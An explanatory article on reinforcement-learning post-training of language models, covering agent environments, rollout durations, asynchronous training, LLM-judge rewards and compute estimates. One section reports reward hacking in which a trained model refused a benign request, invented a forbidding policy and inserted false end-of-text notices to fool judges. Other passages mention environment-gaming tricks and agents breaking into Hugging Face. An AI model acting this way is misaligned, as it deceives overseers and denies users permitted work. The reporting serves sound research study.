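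Other kinds of tool use have no comparable public archive, so the company generates the tasks. A language model invents a travel-booking or inventory system, fills its database and writes requests that a user might make. The verifier can then check whether the database ends up in the right state. This produced more than 150 environments and 130,000 tasks. Some of the tasks need no tool and are included to discourage unnecessary calls. Companies also build environments from their own products. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* mentions hundreds of thousands of environments in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*, also from Microsoft AI, describes training a coding model further in a spreadsheet environment.

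Microsoft AI found that mixing mathematics, science and competitive programming into agent training made training more stable and made the model better at software work. Agent tasks neither helped nor hurt performance on single-turn problems.

### How long an attempt takes

Microsoft AI measured a million rollouts from one day of a production run. A chart of the results, which Lambert shows in the November 2026 talk, gives these medians:

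| Type of task | Duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

The median software attempt takes 13 times as long as the median mathematics attempt, but each attempt still yields only one final score. Competitive programming takes 34 minutes in a single turn, so tools are not the only cause of long attempts. Lambert estimates that attempts lasting an hour or more probably use millions of tokens.

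Researchers outside the large companies often set tighter limits on each attempt. *Li²SAO* (2026), which tests training algorithms on software tasks, stops each attempt after 300 turns or an hour. A one-hour limit would have cut off more than half of Microsoft AI's software attempts, so results from smaller experiments may not apply to the longest tasks.

### One reward for hundreds of steps

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to a result. Microsoft AI keeps GRPO's simple approach of giving every token in an attempt the same advantage, even though a software attempt involves many more decisions than a mathematics solution.

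A rough calculation shows how crude this is. Suppose each turn carries an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt. The chance of getting through 249 turns is

$$0.99^{249} \approx 0.08$$

so about 8% of attempts succeed. A failed attempt contains 2.7 ruinous mistakes on average, and the update discourages the other 246 turns just as strongly. Real agents can often notice a mistake and undo it, so their odds are better than this, but most of what a failed attempt contains may still be good work.

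By the same arithmetic, cutting the chance of a ruinous mistake from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate from 8% to 78%, so small gains in reliability produce large gains in reward. But it takes many attempts to find out which habits made the difference. Microsoft AI typically samples 16 attempts at a task, and samples a full group of 128 only if between 1 and 12 of them succeed. If each attempt took 93 minutes, the full group alone would use about 200 hours of rollout time.

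Another approach is to reward intermediate progress. *SWE-MILE* (2026) compares rewarding milestones with rewarding only the final outcome. Attempts grew longer over training in both cases, partly because the training method gave hard tasks more retries. They grew most with the outcome-only reward, and at one point fewer of them finished within their budget. That makes sense, because an outcome-only reward doesn't penalize wasted turns in an attempt that eventually passes. However, each milestone is another proxy that a model can learn to satisfy without getting closer to a working program.

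### Why long attempts force asynchronous training

In the simplest training setup, the model generates a batch of attempts, the trainer updates the model, and the new version generates the next batch. The drawback, according to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training system, is that most of the chips sit idle until the slowest attempt in the batch finishes. With agents, the wait can be very long. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports an experiment in which one attempt took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours.

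Asynchronous training avoids this wait by splitting the chips into two pools. One pool generates attempts continuously, while the other updates the model using whichever attempts have finished and sends over new parameters from time to time. The gains are substantial:

- Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, reported training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems.
- *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) roughly doubled the speed on software tasks.
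- *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to do machine learning engineering, cut the average training step from 97.0 minutes to 50.8.

Generating attempts uses most of the hardware. In Microsoft AI's largest run, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated attempts and the other 768 updated the model.

#### The cost of stale data

The trainer may update the model many times during a two-hour attempt. The finished attempt is then stale, meaning it records choices the current model might no longer make. GRPO's probability ratio corrects for small differences between the old and new versions, but becomes less reliable as those differences grow. Some systems also load new parameters in the middle of an attempt, so several versions of the model each generate part of it. *Li²SAO* switches versions only between an agent's steps, so a single version generates each step.

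Developers disagree about how stale training data can be. *MCP-Universe RL* allows data one update old. In NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study*, four steps proved too many for software tasks in preliminary experiments. Chen and colleagues allowed 16. Microsoft AI sends out new parameters after every five updates and discards attempts more than eight versions old, which comes to 40 updates. These numbers are hard to compare because batch size and learning rate determine how far one update moves the model, but they suggest that each system's limit has to be found by experiment.

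Staleness also affects hard tasks most, because the longest attempts are usually at the hardest problems. Microsoft AI noticed this as it raised the length limit, and lowered its learning rate by a tenth to keep training stable. Discarding stale attempts risks throwing away the tasks a model has most to learn from. So does the common practice of starting more attempts than needed and dropping any that are unfinished when the batch is full. Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of their attempts this way in one run.

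Asynchronous training doesn't remove all the waiting either. In that run the trainer was idle 30% of the time, even though three times as many chips were generating attempts as were updating the model. In another run, with the chips split equally, it was idle 74% of the time, partly because the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt and those problems gave it nothing to learn from. Containers can also cause delays. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 attempts at once, exceeding their account's limits, some containers took an hour to start.

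GRPO also adds a delay because it needs a whole group of attempts before it can calculate their average reward. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that needs only one attempt per task. Its developers used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Without a group average, the trainer needs another way to estimate the expected reward, which PPO did with an extra network.

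### Composer, a model trained inside its product

Cursor trains its Composer models to work in its AI code editor. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes two phases of training. Cursor first continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on data with an emphasis on code. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in an environment designed to match the real editor as closely as possible. Lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning, so the first phase remained important.

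During training, Composer uses a full set of coding tools, including search, programs that check code for errors, and a sandboxed command line. If the project won't run, these tools are of little use, and training can use computing time on a task without getting a reward signal from it. Cursor's *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* describes how the company uses agents to prepare each codebase. One agent defines what a successful setup would look like, and another installs packages and adjusts settings to try to achieve it.

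According to conference organiser AI Engineer's account of a Cursor talk, the servers running the model send each tool request to separate environment servers and wait for the result. Cursor spreads the work across processes so that one attempt slowly installing a package doesn't hold up the others. At the time, the company was also building Cloud Agents, a product that loads a customer's code onto a remote machine and works on it there, so it needed similar infrastructure for customers and for training.

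An unrealistic training environment can also teach the model tricks that would be of no use to a customer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that a model that recognises a fake environment starts behaving differently and tries tricks to get a better reward.

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor says in *Composer 2.5* that credit assignment is getting harder because an attempt can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. It added "targeted RL with textual feedback", which uses written feedback to give the model more guidance than a single number can. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

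### Rewards for work no program can check

Tests can't determine whether an explanation suits a beginner or a report answers the question its reader had in mind. Here, trainers use another language model as the grader, often with a rubric, a list of specific criteria. The grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the trainer combines the verdicts into a reward. In a simple scheme, a response that meets seven criteria out of ten earns 0.7. Specific criteria make each judgement easier, but somebody still has to choose the right ones.

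Microsoft AI combines several kinds of reward. A program checks instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words". For criteria that need judgement, model graders check each response several times, and the system averages the results. A reward model scores general quality. For factual questions, a confident correct answer earns the most, a hesitant correct one earns less, and a confident wrong one earns the least. Declining to answer is neutral. These rewards give the model some incentive to admit ignorance but not to hedge everything.

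Adding all these scores together could let a well-written but dangerous answer outscore a safe one. Microsoft AI found that its reward model, trained on scores from 1 to 5, gave at least 3 to 87.8% of responses that broke its safety policy. The company therefore gives the minimum reward to any response that fails the safety check. For some other tasks, a less important reward counts only when every attempt in the group ties on the more important one.

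Graders also introduce biases. Rubrics tended to make responses longer and more heavily formatted, so Microsoft AI penalised responses whose length fell outside a normal range. It scored style as 0, 1 or 2, and found this harder for models to exploit than finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt.

### Testing graders that reason

A judge model that reasons before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* by using such judges to train other models. They used scores from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the "gold standard". They trained smaller judges, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 examples to predict those scores.

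Some of the smaller judges gave a score straight away. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well, then went through GRPO with a higher reward for scores closer to the gold judge's. The researchers used each judge to train small language models on new prompts. The reward was the judge's expected score,

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the judge gives to score $x$. This can separate two responses even when the judge's most likely score for both is 7. The gold judge then scored the trained models on 1,000 prompts they had not seen. Reasoning judges were expensive: by default, they ran on as many GPUs as the training itself.

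Models trained with judges that did not reason eventually got close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a drift penalty didn't prevent it either. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

The results looked like a success until the researchers read the responses. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. A model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused, citing a platform policy. It then announced the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a policy forbidding the request. The researchers inspected about 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times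 to warn against it, but this didn't work.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, just below the 92.4% of o3, a much stronger OpenAI reasoning model. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses reached 86.2%, almost level with o3's 86.8%. That version inserted false end-of-text notices and invented extra requirements that its own answer met.

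A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted the results of training with that judge. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, and the gold judge's scores for the models trained with each judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
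| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are much more effective at producing models the gold judge rates highly. That is true, but in the case they examined most closely, the highly rated answers were useless. A likely explanation is that judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning learned its weaknesses too, so tricks that worked on the small judge also worked on the gold judge. The 4B judge not trained on that reasoning agreed with the gold judge almost as often, but the tricks that worked on it did not work on the gold judge.

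The Llama model was the extreme case. Models based on Qwen scored lower on Arena-Hard-V2, so the starting model affects how far this exploitation goes. The rubric result is more worrying for current practice. Rubrics made the judge more accurate, but the models trained with it still learned to exploit it, and rubrics are a common way to extend reinforcement learning to work without a checkable answer.

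## How much compute moved into post-training

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used under 2% as many operations as GPT-3's pretraining. By late 2026, according to one estimate, post-training took more than half of all computing at OpenAI and Anthropic. Post-training compute has grown, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts operations for one model and the second covers all computing at two companies.

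### Operations, chip-hours and budgets

Training operations are the additions and multiplications performed to produce a finished model. By a common rule of thumb, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to process one token and about $6N$ to learn from it, because learning also requires working out how each parameter affected the result. Pretraining a model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

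Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, and they are closer to what a company pays for. The two are related by

$$\text{operations} = \text{chip-hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work actually achieves.

A research budget covers much more than the final run of each released model. It also includes small trial runs, synthetic data, failed ideas and unreleased models.

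### Why rollouts use chips poorly

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In a rollout, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must generate them one at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. To compute at full speed, it must do roughly 295 operations for every byte it reads. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and a parameter usually occupies two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte. A chip generating one rollout at a time would therefore use about 0.3% of its arithmetic speed.

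The remedy is to generate hundreds of rollouts at once, so that the chip uses each parameter many times per read. But each rollout also needs memory to store a record of its earlier tokens. Lambert points out that this record grows quickly in long rollouts, so fewer of them fit in memory. Agents that stop to wait for a test suite make the problem worse.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning (RL), the main text assumes 5 to 20% but the appendix gives 1 to 10%, so even specialists have only a loose idea of this number. If a company splits its chip-hours evenly between pretraining and RL, and pretraining runs at 25% utilisation, RL accounts for about 4% of the computation performed if it runs at 1%, and about 44%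 if it runs at 20%.

| Utilisation in RL | RL's share of chip-hours | RL's share of operations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 29% |
| 5% | 50% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% | 4% |

### From o1 to o3

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam. One plotted accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other against test-time compute, the compute the model uses while answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. OpenAI removed the numbers from these axes, so the charts show how accuracy rose with compute but not how much compute was used.

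DeepSeek disclosed more about its compute. It reported that R1-Zero, an early reinforcement learning run, took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, which comes to about 101,000 chip-hours. That is just under 4% of the roughly 2.66 million chip-hours it reported for pretraining the base model.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. OpenAI showed this multiple in a chart in the launch video but again left out the absolute amount. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) describes a widespread belief that even o3's reinforcement learning used much less compute than its pretraining, which took about $10^{25}$ operations. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, wrote in June 2025 that companies' spending on reinforcement learning was still generally small next to pretraining.

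Increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold from such a low base adds little to total training compute. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrates this by supposing that reinforcement learning raised the total to 1.01 times pretraining compute for o1 and 1.1 times for o3. The tenfold increase would then raise the total by only about 9%. Those ratios are guesses, but the point holds for any small starting share.

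### What xAI's Grok 4 chart measured

xAI said in July 2025 that Grok 4 had received ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as Grok 3, as The Information reported the following week. A chart in the launch video went further. It suggested that reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining, which would make Grok 4 the first prominent model with an even split.

Some analysts doubted that this was an even split of operations. They noted that companies selling access to models, including xAI, often charged five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. Reading a prompt is much like pretraining, since all the text is there at the start, while writing an answer is much like generating a rollout. If the price gap reflects a gap in chip time, reinforcement learning gets about a fifth as many operations out of each chip-hour as pretraining. With about $3 \times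 10^{26}$ operations in pretraining, an even split of chip-hours would mean about $6 \times 10^{25}$ in reinforcement learning.

Prices are a weak guide to costs, since they include profit, and the argument also skips a step. A trainer has to learn from the rollouts as well as generate them, and learning uses chips efficiently. But Microsoft AI's division of its chips, from its own largest run, leads to nearly the same answer. Only 768 of the 4,864 chips, or 16%, updated the model. Suppose that those chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining and learned from every token the others generated. Learning takes $6N$ operations per token and generating takes another $2N$, so the whole cluster would do

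$$0.16 \times \frac{6N + 2N}{6N} \approx 0.21$$

of the operations it could do in pretraining. A fifth is therefore a sensible figure for a run of this kind. It applies to Grok 4 only if xAI's bars stood for chip time, which seems likely but which xAI did not spell out.

The clearest ratio from a major developer came that December, when DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. That figure is well above R1-Zero's 4% and well below what xAI's chart implied, but unlike R1-Zero's, it covers all of post-training.

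### Why pretraining stopped growing so fast

Part of the shift came from limits on pretraining. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies ran short of chips, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ operations would take at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work.

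OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute in total than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that applying the new post-training to the larger GPT-4.5 would have taken a lot of high-quality training data and a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was short of time because competitors were catching up, and Anthropic's models were already better at coding.

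Counting compute per model also counts the same pretraining more than once when models share a base. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o. Each model's total therefore includes all of the pretraining compute, although OpenAI ran that pretraining only once. As a result, post-training's share of a company's spending can grow much faster than its share of any single model's compute.

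### The estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic

In SemiAnalysis's breakdown of the two companies' combined compute, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. Lambert showed the breakdown in the November 2026 talk under a heading saying that post-training now takes most of a frontier lab's compute. The numbers come from an outside firm rather than the companies themselves, and the later quarters are marked as estimates.

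The remaining compute, 28% at the start and 38% at the end, covers other work such as serving customers.

Spending on pretraining may have grown even as its share fell from 67% to 7%, because other spending grew much faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at threefold a year. Over the 11 quarters of the estimate, threefold yearly growth multiplies a budget by about 20, and fourfold growth by about 45. If the shares are right, spending on pretraining grew two- to fivefold, while spending on post-training grew by a factor of roughly 225 to 500.

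Lambert gives several reasons why reinforcement learning at the largest companies uses more compute than smaller runs would suggest. Tasks last for hours or days, long rollouts fill up memory, and many environments use language models as graders, which need additional chips. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also estimated that monitoring models' reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A company would pay for the chips to do all this, but much of it would not be included in a count of the operations that shaped the final model.

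### Small final runs inside large budgets

In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news service. This at first seems hard to reconcile with the evidence above. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the count includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic's statement allows for exceptions, and one reply to the post guesses that they include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, and probably Opus 5.5.

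Anthropic also published its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so the published figure gives no further help in dividing up the compute.

By a rough calculation, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations need take only a small part of a big company's budget. On chips of the H100's generation at $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $225 million at a pretraining utilisation of 25%, or about $1.1 billion if it were all reinforcement learning at a utilisation of only 5%. Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for chips and data centres at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If the company spent 55% of that on post-training, as the estimate for the two companies combined would suggest, its post-training bill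 for the quarter was over $5 billion. A $1.1 billion run would be only about a fifth of that, and newer chips would make it cheaper.

Most of the post-training compute must then go to something other than the final runs of typical models, unless SemiAnalysis's estimate is badly off. That would fit Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on final training runs. To find out whether OpenAI was unusual, Epoch AI looked at two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. It converted the operations used to train each released model into dollars and compared the total with the reported spending on research compute.

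| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video models. Without them, the share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5%. The figures cover all training in the final runs, including pretraining, so they don't isolate post-training. But they show that a company can spend more on post-training than on anything else even if none of its released models used more operations in post-training than in pretraining.

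### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

How much further this can go depends on how much extra compute improves performance. Ord argues that the improvement is rather small, starting from o1's two charts. A later version with numbered axes confirms that both charts span a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning compute. The second line is about half as steep, so by this reading, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. In general, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by $k$ raises accuracy as much as multiplying test-time compute by $\sqrt{k}$.

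The o3 launch chart supports this. It covers a thousandfold increase in training compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3. Across the full range, accuracy on AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, an average of 15.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times as much compute, which is close to Ord's round number.

Ord also compares finished models. o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same accuracy, which is what the rule predicts for ten times the reinforcement learning, since $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. GPT-5 has a similar lead over o3 on software and science questions. This second comparison is weaker evidence for the rule because OpenAI did not disclose how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, and Ord infers another tenfold increase partly because it would fit the rule.

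Reinforcement learning looks even less compute-efficient when compared with pretraining. Earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that 100 times as much pretraining improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much test-time compute. By Ord's rule, matching that gain with reinforcement learning would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord thinks reinforcement learning compute had already grown by about that factor by November 2025, while at most doubling total training compute. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by $(1 + 10)/2 = 5.5$, and further increases raise the total almost proportionally. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before scaling reinforcement learning began to require large increases in total compute.

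### Replies to Ord

Critics accepted much of the data but objected to the comparison. Test-time compute eventually stops helping, and a model with little reinforcement learning may never solve a problem however long it thinks. Taken literally, the rule implies that a version of Grok 4 with 10,000 times less reinforcement learning could catch up by thinking for 100 times as long, which few people would expect. If training raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, a comparison made below that level understates the value of training.

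Ord agrees that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, and thinks most of its value comes from this. But a company has to pay for the training, and then for the longer answers every time someone uses the model. A customer on a $20 monthly subscription is unlikely to pay 100 times as much for somewhat better replies. The critics answer that a model that can finish much longer tasks is worth much more to a business. I find this more convincing for software work than for ordinary chat.

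Ord links the line's shallow slope to how little a model learns from each operation during reinforcement learning, since a long attempt ends in a single reward. This can explain the slope only if efficiency also falls as training goes on. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, its line would shift to the right on a logarithmic chart but keep the same slope.

Longer responses could do exactly that. R1-Zero's responses grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over its first 8,000 steps, in a roughly straight line. If the length of a response is proportional to the number of steps $n$ so far, total compute grows as

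$$C \propto 1 + 2 + \dots + n \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

so 100 times the compute pays for only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute halves. This explanation is encouraging for developers, because they can limit response length. It also suggests that the slope belongs partly to the way OpenAI and DeepSeek ran these experiments and would change with a different recipe.

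The evidence for the rule comes mostly from one company and one mathematics exam, so the factor of 10,000 is not very reliable outside that setting. Ord's point about cost has held up better. Reinforcement learning was cheap when it was a small addition to pretraining, but it no longer is if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right.

### Curves with a ceiling

o1's lines cannot go on rising forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, and Ord takes them to be the middle of a longer S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Their formula for accuracy after an amount of compute $C$ is

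$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, reaches the halfway point after 10,000 chip-hours, and has a $B$ of 1. It scores 40% at 10,000 chip-hours, 50% at 30,000, 56% at 90,000 and just under 59% at 270,000. Each step triples the compute, but the gains shrink from ten points to six and then to less than three. On a logarithmic chart the middle of this curve looks almost straight, so a developer who sees only that part can't tell how close the ceiling is.

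Khatri and colleagues' main result is that a stable training recipe's performance follows a curve closely enough to be predicted. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours, about as many as R1-Zero took, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. Companies have had forecasts of this kind for pretraining for years, and can use them to abandon a poor idea before paying for the full run.

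Khatri and colleagues also tested which choices change the ceiling and which only change how fast a model reaches it. The methods for averaging loss over tokens and normalising advantages, which several fixes to GRPO had targeted, mostly affected speed. Computing the final step of token prediction at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that model used.

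Each ceiling therefore depends on the model and the training recipe. A company that reaches its ceiling can often improve results more by changing the base model or the method than by buying more chip-hours, which is another reason so much of the research budget goes to experiments. However, the predictions were for unseen mathematics problems of the same kind as the training problems. They may not be as accurate for software agents, whose tasks and rewards vary much more.

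## How much of the capability gain came from post-training

Compute figures don't measure how much capability companies gained from training. Pretraining losses provide better evidence. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released the losses of OpenAI's models and proposed that companies use such figures to pace AI development. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's. Because pretraining loss describes only the base model, researchers can now find models whose bases predict text equally well and compare their capabilities after post-training.

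### Measuring the base model

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each actual token, averaged over all the tokens in a body of text. A model that gave three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would have a loss of about 1.03, most of it from the last token.

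OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. A long chain of thought does not lower the loss, because the model has to predict existing text without thinking first. The loss is useful here because it leaves out what reasoning training adds.

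### Measuring the finished model

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's public *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale, since no single benchmark covers the whole period. A test that was hard in 2023 is useless in 2026 because every leading model gets nearly everything right.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how to build a smaller index of this kind for mathematics. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

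$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once, so two models can get comparable scores without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match ECI.

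AECI and ECI scores are not comparable, because a point on either scale has meaning only within that scale, and the two have diverged. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Anthropic gives its Fable 5.1 model 174.6 on AECI, while the model's public ECI score is 164.

### Equal losses, unequal models

The table gives figures from Kaplan's charts, as reported by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so their loss figures cannot be compared with each other.

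| Model | Loss of base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pretraining, and its base model is clearly better than o3's, but it scored 12 points lower than o3. A limit based only on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is one of Kaplan's objections to using loss as a limit.

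GPT-4.5 also provides a rough estimate of how much a lower loss raises the score. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for about 0.7 of the 22 points between them. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from something the loss does not capture, and this would hold even if the rate were wrong by a factor of five.

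The Claude models show the same pattern with a smaller gain, 10.5 points across three models. Most of it came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. But Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 2.9 points without that ability, so not all of the improvement came from reasoning.

### What the comparison cannot separate

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That is likely, but several things changed at once between the two models, and their equal pretraining losses show only that the gain came from something that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

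The most important difference between the models is thinking time. o1 and o3 write thousands of tokens before they answer, while GPT-4o mostly answers straight away, so some of the 22 points on the index come from compute used at test time. This effect is hard to separate from that of the reasoning training, because a model without the training gets much less out of extra tokens. To measure how much comes from test-time compute, OpenAI would have to publish scores for all three models at the same number of output tokens.

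Better data is another possible cause of the gain. A company that writes better examples for supervised fine-tuning, or collects them from a stronger model, will get a better model without changing its reinforcement learning. This could explain Claude 3.6 Sonnet's improvement.

Companies also train models further between pretraining and reinforcement learning, often on code, mathematics and long documents. Cursor did this with Kimi K2.5 before training Composer. This training resembles pretraining because the model still predicts text, but a loss figure measured beforehand won't reflect it. The published figures don't establish which stage the gains should be attributed to.

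Loss can also shift for reasons largely unrelated to ability. Kaplan notes that a developer can make a model's loss look worse without hurting the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable. Nobody had a reason to manipulate loss in these ways before November 2026, but even without manipulation, differences of a few thousandths mean little.

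The contributions of pretraining and post-training also may not simply add together. Reinforcement learning works better on a better base model, so some of o3's gain depended on the quality of GPT-4o's pretraining. Pachocki takes this view much further, describing most other techniques as "harnessing" intelligence that pretraining creates. The equal-loss comparison shows that those techniques improved a great deal between 2024 and 2025 while the pretrained intelligence stayed the same, which is consistent with his view.

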